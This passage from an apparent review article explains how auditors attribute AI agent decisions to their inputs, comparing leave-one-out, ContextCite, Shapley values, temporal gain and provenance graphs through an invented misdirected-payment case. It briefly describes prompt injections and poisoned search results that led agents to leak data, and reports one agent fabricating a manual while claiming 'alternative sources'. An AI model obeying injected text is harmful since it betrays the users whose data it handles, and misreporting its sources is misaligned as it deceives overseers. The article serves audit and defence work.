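# Auditing the Decisions of AI Agents: Attribution, Calibration and the Independence of the Auditor

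## Agents, decisions and audits

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools, such as a database or a payment service, with limited human supervision. Auditing an agent means examining the evidence of what it did against a stated criterion and reaching an opinion that other people can rely on. Much of the technical work concerns attribution, which traces an action back to the information that led to it, and calibration, which is measured by comparing the confidence an agent reports with how often it is right. Both also raise a much older question from financial auditing about whether the auditor is independent enough of the party being audited.

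There is no sharp line between agents and other software. The international standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, defines an agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve goals. Read literally, this definition would include a thermostat. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore treat agency as a matter of degree, based on how loosely people have specified the objective, how directly the system affects the world, how strongly it pursues goals and how far ahead it plans. A procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without anyone's approval is high on all four. A program that only rates applications and leaves the choice to a person is low on all four, and they consider a conventional model audit enough for it.

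### How a run unfolds

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Some of its output consists of tool calls, which are structured requests, with values filled in, that the surrounding software carries out. The software adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model has to work from, and calls the model again. This loop continues until the task ends or something stops it. A trajectory is the ordered record of one such run: instructions, retrieved documents, tool results, written reasoning and actions.

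In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) sorts the steps of a trajectory into model calls, tool calls, retrievals, memory reads or writes, and branches. He also points out that a trajectory is harder to explain than a single model answer because later decisions depend on earlier steps. A step can therefore have almost no direct effect on the outcome and still matter a great deal, because it changed what happened at a later step.

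The following case is invented.

1. A company instructs its procurement agent to pay invoices that are due, and to use only the bank account listed in the supplier register, which the finance department maintains and trusts.
2. The agent opens an invoice. Attached is a note, from a sender nobody has verified, with a request for payment into an account ending 2086.
3. The agent looks up the supplier in the register, which returns an account ending 4471.
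4. The agent reads its own stored memory of earlier jobs. The memory holds the account it paid last year, ending 2086, which the supplier has since given up.
5. The agent writes a line of reasoning, reports 95% confidence that the payment details are correct, and calls the payment tool with the supplier's name, the amount and the account ending 2086.

The money went to the wrong account. The account number alone does not show why, because the same number was in both the memory and the note.

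Here, a decision is one action in a trajectory together with the values the agent put into it. The payment call is a decision, with its payee, amount and account number, and so is the register lookup. Parts of a single decision can have different origins. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that cancels a flight reservation. The choice to cancel rests on the governing policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's original request. If someone asks only why the agent did it, two auditors could point to different passages and both be right. Similarly, the agent made the payment because an invoice was due, but an auditor needs to ask specifically why it entered 2086.

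### What makes an examination an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it satisfies the audit criteria. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) reproduces this definition on its page *Audit*, with a note that auditors should not be responsible for what they audit. ERA's *Audit evidence* defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that are relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The logged payment call could qualify. It is less clear whether the agent's line of reasoning does, because an auditor can verify that the agent wrote it without verifying that it describes what led the agent to act.

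ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow almost anything definite to serve as an audit criterion, from statutory requirements to an organisation's own policies. In the invented case, the criterion is the company's rule about the supplier register.

A monitoring system watches an agent while it runs and may raise an alarm or block an action, whereas an audit gives an opinion on whether the agent complied. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend continuous automated monitoring alongside periodic deep assessments, because a change to the system can make an earlier audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

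Capability testing measures what a system can do over a set of tasks. Brundage and colleagues would class it as evaluation, their term for any activity that measures or characterises a system, and an audit may well include some capability testing. But a test result showing that an agent paid 99 out of 100 invoices correctly does not explain the payment to 2086. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a related distinction between prospective audits, which probe how a system would behave, and retrospective audits, such as an inquiry into this payment, which examine what it did.

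Debugging is the practice closest to auditing, and the two share many techniques. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) describes agent-debugging methods as ones that replay a run with something changed, or look for a minimal repair, to find the step that caused a failure. An audit, unlike debugging, doesn't have to start from a failure. Liu and colleagues observe that an action can look correct and compliant while its history reveals needless tool use or a policy that nobody enforced. Suppose the unverified note had happened to contain the right account number and the agent had copied it from there. The supplier would have been paid and a debugger would have had no failure to investigate, but the agent would still have relied on a source that the company never approved.

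### Accountability, auditability and auditing

How well the company can answer the supplier's complaint depends on what its systems recorded on the day. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for a violation. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is reconstructing behaviour from that evidence. Their central claim is that an agent system cannot be accountable unless it is auditable. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) argue that an opaque system can still be auditable if outsiders can assess it from its documentation, data trail and logs, although transparency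 and explainability help.

Nian and colleagues write the verdict of a defensible audit as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ) and derive one dimension of auditability from each element. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to the invented payment.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | What the record of the payment would need |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability (s) | What happened? | The payment call with payee, amount and account number |
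| Lifecycle coverage (c) | In what context? | The lookups, the memory read, any blocked or repeated attempts, any human approval |
| Policy checkability (ν) | Is compliance decidable? | The account the register returned, next to the account paid |
| Responsibility attribution (r) | Who was responsible? | The chain from the payment tool back to whoever set the task |
| Evidence integrity (σ) | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against later edits that leave no sign |

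Each dimension can fail while the others hold, and Nian and colleagues define measures that show this. They measure action recoverability with the action coverage rate, which is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity, which is the average share of necessary fields preserved for those actions. A log that gives the time and amount of every payment but omits the payee and account number could not be used to investigate the payment to 2086. If those four fields are the necessary ones, the log's coverage is 100% but its fidelity is 50%.

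Policy checkability adds a third outcome, "undecidable", to "comply" and "violate". A rule is undecidable from the record if it depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, however many events the log contains. To apply the company's rule, for example, an auditor must know what the register contained when the agent paid. If the log recorded only the payment, and the finance department has updated the register since, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent broke the rule. No later analysis can restore a field that left no trace. Mahale reaches the same point from statistics, arguing that an effect is a contrast with what actually happened, so the record a provider keeps determines what anyone can estimate afterwards.

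The framework is more persuasive than the evidence offered with it. To show that current systems fall short, Nian and colleagues report 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects. Most often these are tools that accept unchecked input from the model, and they bear only indirectly on whether a system keeps adequate records. The evidence on delay is more direct. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policy and writes a signed record. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Delay is therefore a weak reason for keeping no record, at least for the calls such a program can intercept. Aegis records the immediate caller well but only part of the chain of delegation behind it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they built all the tools behind their evidence and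 have not yet audited one deployed system on all five dimensions. The scheme is also limited to rules a machine can check, such as "pay only the account in the register", so it cannot cover a rule like "do not pay suspicious invoices".

Legal duties to keep such records have been delayed in the European Union. Mahale notes that the AI Act's right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, but a regulation passed that summer deferred the logging and documentation duties that could support an explanation to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Many company agents may fall outside those duties. Verma and colleagues name hiring, policing, education and medical devices among the high-risk uses, but not paying suppliers.

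### What an auditor can see

The trajectory shows the model's inputs and outputs. To learn more, an auditor needs access to the model itself. Cen and Alur describe several tiers of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs and see the outputs. With access to log-probabilities, the auditor also sees the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs. With access to the weights, the numerical parameters set in training, the auditor can inspect the entire model. An auditor with the weights can also compute the probabilities, so each tier includes the weaker ones. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also examining every component.

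For the misdirected payment, a black-box auditor could delete the unverified note from the context, rerun the last step several times and see whether the account number changes. Token probabilities would show how much more probable 2086 was than 4471, which can't be determined from a single output. With the weights, the auditor could compute gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each piece of input would shift the output. The auditor could also read the activations, the intermediate values inside the model as it processes the text. Some attribution methods need this information.

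Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, and they think access to the whole training pipeline is often unnecessary. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) object that recent audits have relied mainly on this minimum. Access to weights, activations and gradients allows stronger attacks and a more thorough interpretation of the model. They also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access, which includes code, documentation and the findings of internal tests. The two positions partly overlap, since Cen and Alur agree that black-box tests reveal nothing about developers' intentions or practices.

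One of Cen and Alur's arguments is that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. This is plausible for a model that rates one job application at a time, but less so for an agent, whose behaviour also depends on its memory, documents and tool results at the time of the decision. The provider may also have replaced the model since. A rerun is only as good as the reconstructed context, so for a past decision, a complete trajectory is more useful to an auditor than unlimited queries to today's model.

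In practice, auditors often cannot choose how much of an agent they see. Liu and colleagues note that many deployed agents run on models with closed weights, which outsiders can reach only through a programming interface. A company that rents its model this way can see no more of the model than its auditor can. One response is to study the agent's trajectory with a proxy model, a second and usually small model with open weights. Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that how much an auditor sees is separate from whether someone could have fabricated it, so even an auditor with deep access may be looking at fabricated evidence. The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits of AI developers reflect a similar caution. At the lower levels, auditors rely on information the company supplies. Only at the highest can they rule out material deception, and Brundage and colleagues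 consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

### One payment and many payments

Attribution can help explain the single payment. It may trace the number 2086 to the memory, the note or both, and each answer calls for a different repair. An auditor establishes that the payment was wrong from the register and the company's rule, not from attribution. Liu and colleagues also limit their method to the visible trajectory and make no claim about the computation inside the model.

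Calibration is a property of a class of decisions. A perfectly calibrated agent is wrong in about five of every hundred decisions it makes at 95% confidence, and the payment to 2086 may be one of those five. It may equally have come from an agent that is wrong in forty of every hundred such decisions. One bad payment is a reason for suspicion, but measuring the failure rate takes a large number of comparable payments with known outcomes. Even with a precise rate, someone would still have to check the account to find out whether a particular payment was right.

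The company could run both analyses itself, or leave them to the agent's vendor, an outside firm or even the agent. The formulas would be the same, but whoever runs the analyses chooses which payments to count and which records to trust. ISO's definition permits internal audits, so long as the auditors are not responsible for what they examine. Ghanem and Al-Bander think a yes-or-no test of independence is inadequate for agents. They would also ask who controls the auditor, what technology it shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence.

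## Attribution: finding what led to a decision

An attribution assigns influence on a decision to parts of the trajectory. For the payment to account 2086, it would score each component of the agent's context: the company's instruction, the note, the register entry, the stored memory and the line of reasoning. Roughly, a high score means that the agent would have been less likely to enter 2086 without that component, although methods differ on what "without" means. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this contributive attribution and distinguishes it from corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support a statement. If the agent had misread the register and paid account 4417 instead of 4471, no source would support the number it entered, but the register entry would still have led to it.

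Failure attribution, one of several kinds of analysis that look similar, searches for the step that broke a task. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a refund when a customer asks about a delayed parcel. No step failed, but the agent's memory of high scores for earlier refunds explains why it issued this one.

Training-data attribution, which the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) covers, traces a model's output back through its weights to its training data. It cannot find the source of an account number that appeared only in the agent's context during a run.

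Researchers analyze internal activations to study how the model computed its output. Attribution to the trajectory means finding which inputs mattered, and an auditor can often estimate that from output probabilities alone.

The agent can also explain its decision, but the explanation is more output from the same model. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *LMLineage* that even the sources a model cites for its own statements can be unfaithful.

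### Leaving out one component

Most attribution methods need a numerical measure of how strongly a given context supports the decision. Let N be the set of all components and S any subset of it. Let v(S) be the log-probability of the recorded decision when the model's context contains only S. It is 0 if the decision is certain and decreases as the decision becomes less likely.

An attribution score is informative only if the decision being scored is narrow enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score a chosen passage of a response given everything the model wrote before it. An auditor can do the same with the payment call by keeping the payee and amount fixed and scoring only the account number.

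Leave-one-out deletion removes one component i and compares:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

Suppose deleting the memory cuts the probability of 2086 from 95% to 19%. The memory's score is ln 0.95 − ln 0.19, or about 1.6. Scoring takes one forward pass (one run of the model over the text) for each component, plus one for the complete context. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation with approximations, such as computing the scores on a smaller proxy model. Smaller proxies gave scores that matched the target model's less closely.

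An auditor also has to decide what, if anything, replaces a deleted component. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the text without replacing it, but note that a placeholder is possible. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026), which applies deletion to models that answer questions, cautions that the resulting scores describe dependence under the chosen removal method, not a causal mechanism. For example, deleting a sentence can break a chain of reasoning that ran through it.

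With agents, later steps complicate the deletion. The agent wrote its line of reasoning after reading the memory, so that line may already contain 2086. If the auditor deletes the memory but keeps the line, the model can copy the number from there, and the memory's score will be close to zero. The auditor can instead delete the memory and let the agent redo everything that followed. This captures the indirect influence through later steps that Mahale describes, but it takes at least one new run for every component.

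### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

A long document may contain hundreds of sentences, and deleting them one at a time gets expensive. The method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues call ContextCite deletes many at once:

1. Divide the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw n random selections, in which each source has an even chance of staying in.
3. For each selection, compute the probability p that the model gives the original response, and convert it to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, while logits have no limits, so a linear model fits them better.
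4. Fit the equation logit(p) ≈ b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, where x is 1 if a source stayed in and 0 if not.
5. Use the weights w as the attribution scores.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. It needs few deletions because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sources. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random deletions gave a good fit, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98. Across three sets of summarisation and question-answering tasks, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or outperformed leave-one-out, gradients, semantic similarity and attention weights (the weights with which a model combines information from different tokens). Attention did nearly as well on one of the two models tested and poorly on the other.

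Whether ContextCite needs fewer forward passes than leave-one-out depends on the number of sources. Liu and colleagues ran ContextCite with 64 forward passes per question on agent trajectories where leave-one-out needed only about 41 on average.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested the method on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a document. ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is encouraging for an auditor who suspects the note on the invoice, but an injection that overrides everything else is a favourable case because one source accounts for nearly all of the effect. The procurement case is harder because the memory contains the same account number as the note, and a linear model has no term for interactions between sources.

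### Shapley values and interactions

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a group among its members. Here the members are the n components, and the winnings are the change in v between an empty context and the complete one. To calculate it, add the components one at a time, record how much each changes v when it joins, and average over every possible order. As a formula:

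φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all selections S that leave out i. This is the only division with all four properties listed in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping*: the scores add up to the total change, components that play identical roles get equal scores, scores from separate games can be added, and a component that never changes v gets zero.

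An exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ selections. Eight components require 256 evaluations, and forty would require more than a trillion. For long trajectories, an auditor therefore has to group components or estimate the average from a sample.

Harsanyi interactions use the same evaluations to separate what components do together from what they do individually. For a set of components B:

I(B) = Σ (−1)^(|B| − |Z|) v(Z), summed over all selections Z from B

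The interaction between two components A and B is v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(empty). A negative value means that the components overlap, and a positive value means that their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. A component's Shapley value is the sum of its shares when each interaction is split equally among its members. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) uses this split in its proofs. The equal split makes the scores easy to read but hides whether a component acted alone.

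Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, applied both formulas to tool calls. They built 450 tasks, each with eight removable pieces of evidence, and scored all 256 selections of that evidence. Their score sums log-odds instead of log-probabilities, but the formulas are the same.

One of their cases closely resembles the misdirected payment. A traveller had authorised two bags, but an old stored preference was for four. With everything in context, the model entered two. When Liao and colleagues removed the authorisation, it entered four, and when they removed the old preference as well, it went back to two. An auditor who saw only the correct result from the full context would not have known that the model would use the old preference if the authorisation were missing.

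The objection to this kind of analysis is that most of the 256 contexts never occurred. Liao and colleagues found that interactions involving unauthorised, competing evidence were over-represented when they averaged over incomplete contexts, but not near the complete one, so they treat the analysis as a secondary diagnostic. The analysis also added little to predictions of whether removing the unauthorised evidence would change an action in a weakened context. A simple score difference ranked a changed case above an unchanged one 85% of the time, compared with 81% for Shapley interactions and 87% for the two together.

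Interactions between pieces of evidence proved more useful for choosing what to examine. Liao and colleagues lengthened some contexts to 16 pieces of evidence and selected eight for closer study. Selecting by individual scores kept 79% of the unauthorised competing evidence. Using pairs as well raised this to 88%, but took 193 evaluations instead of 101.

### Gradient saliency

An auditor who has the model's weights can avoid deletion altogether. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers it can compute with, and the auditor takes the gradient of the log-probability of the decision a with respect to those numbers:

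saliency(token) = ‖∇ₑ log p(a | context)‖₁

Here e is the token's embedding, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. One forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough to score every token at once. Liu and colleagues use two forward passes and one backward pass on a proxy model, because they compare the recorded action with an alternative that depends on the auditor's question.

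Saliency needs few passes through the model but can need a lot of memory. When Qian and colleagues tried it on agent trajectories, some of the longer ones exceeded the memory available. The scores are also harder to interpret than the result of a deletion. They are never negative, so a token that pushed the agent away from 2086 can score as highly as one that pushed it towards 2086. They measure the effect of tiny changes to a token, whereas an auditor usually wants to know what would have happened without the document. Liu and colleagues add that saliency can pick out generic features of a text's structure that have little to do with the auditor's question.

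### Temporal gain, drop and hold

Qian and colleagues designed their method specifically for agents, and it uses the order in which information arrived. The first stage finds the important components, and the second finds the important sentences inside them.

In the first stage, the auditor reveals the trajectory to the model one component at a time and records the log-probability of the final action a after each:

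ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

The temporal gain of a component is the change it brings, gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁. This requires one scoring pass per component. Here is how it might look for the account number in the payment, with invented probabilities:

| Component revealed | Probability of 2086 | Temporal gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.1% | (starting point) |
| Note on the invoice | 40% | +6.0 |
| Register result, 4471 | 5% | −2.1 |
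| Stored memory | 50% | +2.3 |
| Line of reasoning | 95% | +0.6 |

The note has by far the largest gain, even though the register result almost cancelled its effect and the memory then made the payment likely again. This is partly because the gains are logarithmic. A model has almost no chance of producing an account number it has not been given, so the first component to contain the number gets a very large gain. The problem should be smaller when the model is choosing a tool, since it is given the list of tools from the start.

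In the second stage, the auditor takes a component with a high gain and scores each sentence s in it. The context, or prefix, runs from the start of the trajectory to the end of that component.

- Drop(s) = log p(a | prefix) − log p(a | prefix without s). This is high if the sentence is necessary.
- Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | prefix). This is high if the sentence is sufficient on its own.

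The sentence's score is the sum of the two. Since log p(a | prefix) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, it cancels:

Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | prefix without s)

The combined score therefore compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. A sentence that is necessary but insufficient can get the same score as one that is sufficient but unnecessary, so an auditor who cares about the difference should report drop and hold separately. The prefix also stops at the chosen component, so for a sentence in the note, neither number reflects what the agent later read in the register or its memory.

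Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight trajectories. They designed seven themselves and took one, the incorrect research answer, from the public benchmark GAIA. Four show ordinary behaviour and four show undesirable behaviour.

| What the agent did | Component with the highest gain |
|---|---|
| Recommended a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be frugal | User's report that an expensive laptop had paid off |
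| Moved a delivery from the front door to the garage | Memory step that recorded heavy rain and high risk |
| Recommended gentle exercise | Its own earlier reply about the user's knee injury |
| Sent private address data to a stranger | Email containing an injected instruction |
| Answered two questions about a memo | User's request, followed by the memo |
| Gave "Belarus" as the answer to a research question, incorrectly | First page of search results |
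| Invented a training manual after its searches failed | User's own description of the missing report |
| Added up the cost of a procurement list | Contents of the file |

The invented manual is perhaps the most interesting case for an auditor to follow up, because the agent claimed to have found "alternative sources" while the attribution pointed to the user's own prompt.

Eight trajectories are weak evidence that the method works in general. Most have one obvious driver, and the same model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, both produced and scored them, so they provide no evidence about proxy models. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and Qian and colleagues kept only those that all five had marked. The top-scoring sentence was among them 94% of the time with drop and hold, against 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. The exact figures are multiples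 of one sixteenth, so the difference may be only two components out of sixteen. The annotators also judged which sentences looked influential, without measuring which ones changed the action.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares temporal gain with leave-one-out on 1,349 trajectories, using labels that a language model helped to write. Temporal gain ranked the labelled main cause first in 37% of them, and leave-one-out did so in 54%. For actions in line with the user's task, temporal gain did better, with 62% against 37% for leave-one-out. Qian and colleagues' eight cases are therefore weak evidence of how well temporal gain will work on a new kind of trajectory.

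### Lineage outside the model

Other methods from 2026 trace information through the logs without rerunning the agent's model for every component. They record where a piece of content came from, which is called its lineage or provenance.

Hou and colleagues built LMLineage, a separate service that receives a copy of the agent's session and needs no access to the agent's model. For each sentence the agent writes, LMLineage searches every input document for the passage with the most similar words, then uses embeddings to compare that passage's meaning with the sentence's. It records the best match as the source and the degree of similarity as the confidence, and assigns whatever is left over to the model's own knowledge.

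In the main test, LMLineage correctly identified the type of source (user prompt, web page or the model itself) for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which model wrote them. Comparing each sentence with every input sentence was slower and less accurate, at 41% to 57%. Unlike a short prompt, a web page with thousands of sentences is likely to contain a close match by chance.

These figures call for caution because the reference labels cover 71 sentences from ten Chinese question-answering cases, and a language model helped produce the labels. Hou and colleagues also wrote the labels for one model's answers but used them to score answers from three others. The confidence figures are unreliable for telling sources apart, since stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of about 45 percentage points.

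Another, more basic limit is that matching content shows only that an output resembles an input, which is closer to corroborative than to contributive attribution. The account number 2086 would match the note and the memory equally well.

In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a source can affect an action. In explicit propagation, the source's content appears in the action, possibly reworded. In implicit control, the source changes what the agent does without its content appearing in the action. In one of their examples, a poisoned search result causes an agent to send its findings to an outside address instead of running code as it normally would. Comparing texts cannot establish that influence. Their system, NeuroTaint, therefore starts with a graph built from the logs and looks for matching content. If it finds none, it removes or replaces the suspected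 source and checks whether the action would still occur. The graph also tracks the origin of stored content across sessions, which would help an auditor find out how 2086 got into the agent's memory last year.

NeuroTaint found 94% of the real flows in a benchmark of 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues wrote themselves, and 92% of the flows it reported were real. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) also uses a graph, which links each argument of a tool call to the earlier call or prompt that supplied it. If it cannot identify a source, it labels the source unknown and treats it as hostile. *AttriGuard* (2026) uses causal attribution while the agent is running to defend against injected instructions.

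An auditor who receives such a graph should ask how each link was made. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes links that the software recorded as they happened, those that a person or model inferred afterwards, those that the agent declared itself, and those computed from the rest of the graph. If the agent declared the link from the payment to the register, that link would be no better as evidence than the agent's own explanation.

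### Two sources for one account number

The methods disagree most about the note and the memory, which both contained 2086. A simplified case shows why. Let v be 1 if the agent enters 2086 and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the note and the memory can each be present or absent while the rest of the context stays fixed.

Suppose first that either source would have been enough, so that v(note) = v(memory) = v(both) = 1 and v(neither) = 0. Leave-one-out gives the note a score of v(both) − v(memory) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the memory also scores 0. These scores could be misread as showing that neither source influenced the decision. The Shapley value averages each source's contribution over the two possible orders. The note adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5, and the same holds for the memory. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the negative value suggests that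 the two sources overlap.

Now suppose that the agent needed both the note and the memory. Perhaps it would not have trusted an unverified note on its own, or an old record that contradicted the register, but took each as confirmation of the other. Then v(both) = 1 and the other three values are 0. Leave-one-out gives 1 to the note and 1 to the memory, which add up to 2, more than the total effect of 1. The Shapley values are again 0.5 each. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1.

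Temporal gain depends on the order in which the agent reads its sources. In the procurement run, the agent read the note before it consulted its memory. If either source alone is enough to produce the decision, the note scores 1 and the memory 0. These scores would be reversed if the agent had consulted its memory before opening the invoice. If both sources are needed, the one read last scores 1 and the other 0.

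| Method | Counterfactual question | Either is enough (note, memory) | Both are needed (note, memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | What if only this source had been missing? | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Linear fit, without a penalty | What does this source add on average across random selections? | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley value | What does it add on average across all orders? | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
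| Harsanyi interaction | How far does the joint effect differ from the sum of the separate ones? | −1 for the pair | +1 for the pair |
| Temporal gain | What did it add at the moment it arrived? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Drop plus hold | Does this source alone do better than the context without it? | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The last row applies the sentence formula as if the note and memory were two sentences in one document. An irrelevant third sentence would score −1, so the formula still ranks the two real sources above it, but it does not distinguish the two situations. The linear fit is off by 0.25 at each of the four values of v in both situations, so a poor fit is a useful sign that sources are interacting. Gradient saliency measures only the effect of small changes around the complete context, so, like leave-one-out, it can miss a source's influence when one source backs up another.

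If either source alone was enough, blocking unverified notes would not be a sufficient repair, because the old account would stay in the memory and the next payment could go to 2086 again. If both were needed, fixing either one would have prevented the payment. Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 fit both cases, so the auditor has to delete the sources together as well as separately to find out which applies. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which adapts Shapley values to workflows with several agents, also notes that alternative sources require joint interventions.

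The same effect may explain part of what Chen and colleagues found. In their task-aligned trajectories, when other steps came between the labelled cause and the action, leave-one-out ranked the cause first only 12% of the time, compared with 47% for temporal gain. The cause was often the user's request. Later steps tend to repeat a request, so deleting the original changes little, whereas temporal gain scores the request before later steps repeat it.

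These scores are all correct, because each measures something different. An audit report should therefore state, along with the number, which part of the decision the auditor scored, what the auditor removed or replaced, and whether later steps stayed fixed. A company learns very little from "The memory has an attribution of 0.5." The report could instead say "With the note deleted and everything else unchanged, the agent still paid 2086," which someone else can check.

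## How attributions are tested

Anyone with access to the model can check the statement "With the note deleted and everything else unchanged, the agent still paid 2086" by repeating the deletion. A claim that the stored memory caused the payment is much harder to check, because the run happened once and its record can't show what the agent would have done without the memory. A rerun only approximates this. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that a model on a provider's servers can give different outputs for the same input even with sampling randomness turned off, so a changed payment may not be due to the deletion.

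A new attribution method that agrees with leave-one-out is a good substitute for it, but that agreement doesn't show that the attributions are correct. Leave-one-out deletes one source at a time, so it can miss a source when a second one provides the same support.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution or explanation matches what influenced the decision. A convincing account of why an agent made a payment can be unfaithful. An early test of saliency maps for image classifiers replaced the trained model's weights with random ones. If the map hardly changed, it could not have been showing anything the model had learned. This kind of test can expose a bad method, but passing it does not show that the method finds the right cause. For agents, researchers compare attributions with human-annotated traces, change the context to see whether the action changes, or plant a cause in advance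 to see whether the method finds it.

### Agreement with annotated traces

Liu and colleagues built A³Bench, a benchmark in which the auditor's question is part of the input. It contains 1,396 questions about actions recorded in runs of τ²-bench, a simulation of customer-service work, and AgentDojo, which tests agents against injected instructions. The questions cover four relations between an action and its history.

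| Relation | What the auditor asks | Example from the invented payment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | Which rule governed the action? | The rule about the supplier register |
| Parameter provenance | Where did this value come from? | The origin of 2086 |
| Failure propagation | Which earlier failure led to this action? | A register lookup that failed and had to be repeated |
| Unsafe behaviour | What drew the agent into an unsafe action? | The payment request in the note |

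For each question, the annotation lists the single step where the relevant information first took effect (the source) and the later steps that carried it to the action. A typical run has more than 20 steps before the action, most of them irrelevant to the question.

Liu and colleagues' own method is the version of gradient saliency described earlier, in which a proxy model compares the recorded action with an alternative that lacks whatever the auditor is asking about. For "Why 2086?", the alternative would be to proceed without committing to that account number. The proxy chooses between the two, and the method raises the gradient scores of tokens similar in meaning to the question. Since a model may favour option A regardless of its content, the method presents the choice twice with the labels swapped and averages the results.

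Liu and colleagues compared this with three methods from the previous section, using three proxies. The table shows how often each method ranked the annotated source first and how often in the top five.

| Proxy | Rank of the source | ContextCite | Leave-one-out | Temporal gain | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | First | 42% | 45% | 26% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Top five | 64% | 68% | 61% | 84% |
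| Granite 3.3-2B | First | 38% | 32% | 0.1% | 57% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | Top five | 59% | 56% | 49% | 87% |
| SmolLM3-3B | First | 37% | 34% | 7% | 54% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Top five | 61% | 57% | 59% | 81% |

With Qwen3.5-2B, the new method ranked the right source first less often than either ContextCite or leave-one-out. The new method is better for an auditor who reads the five highest-ranked steps, whichever proxy it uses, but not necessarily for one who reads only the first.

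The comparison favours the new method because the other three were not given the question. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of their method without the question, scoring it by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct source. With Qwen3.5-2B, this version scored 0.37, below leave-one-out's 0.56. With the other two proxies it scored 0.55 and 0.57, still ahead of ContextCite and leave-one-out, which scored between 0.45 and 0.50. Access to the question therefore accounts for the whole advantage with Qwen3.5-2B, but only part of it with the other two proxies.

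The rankings depend on the question. In 40 runs, Liu and colleagues kept the action fixed and replaced the question with one about a different relation. The original source's score fell from 0.67 to 0.36, and the correct source for the new question scored 0.70. The same happened when both questions were about values in the same tool call, although the scores were lower.

The complete system combines all three proxies. If they agree on the top source, the system accepts it. Otherwise, a slightly larger open model chooses among their leading candidates. On 1,041 questions held back for testing, the system named the right source 64.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 61.2% to 67.8%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the commercial models given the whole trajectory to read, was right 60.4% of the time (57.3% to 63.6%). The two intervals overlap, and accuracy differed widely between the relations.

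| Relation | System of three proxies | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
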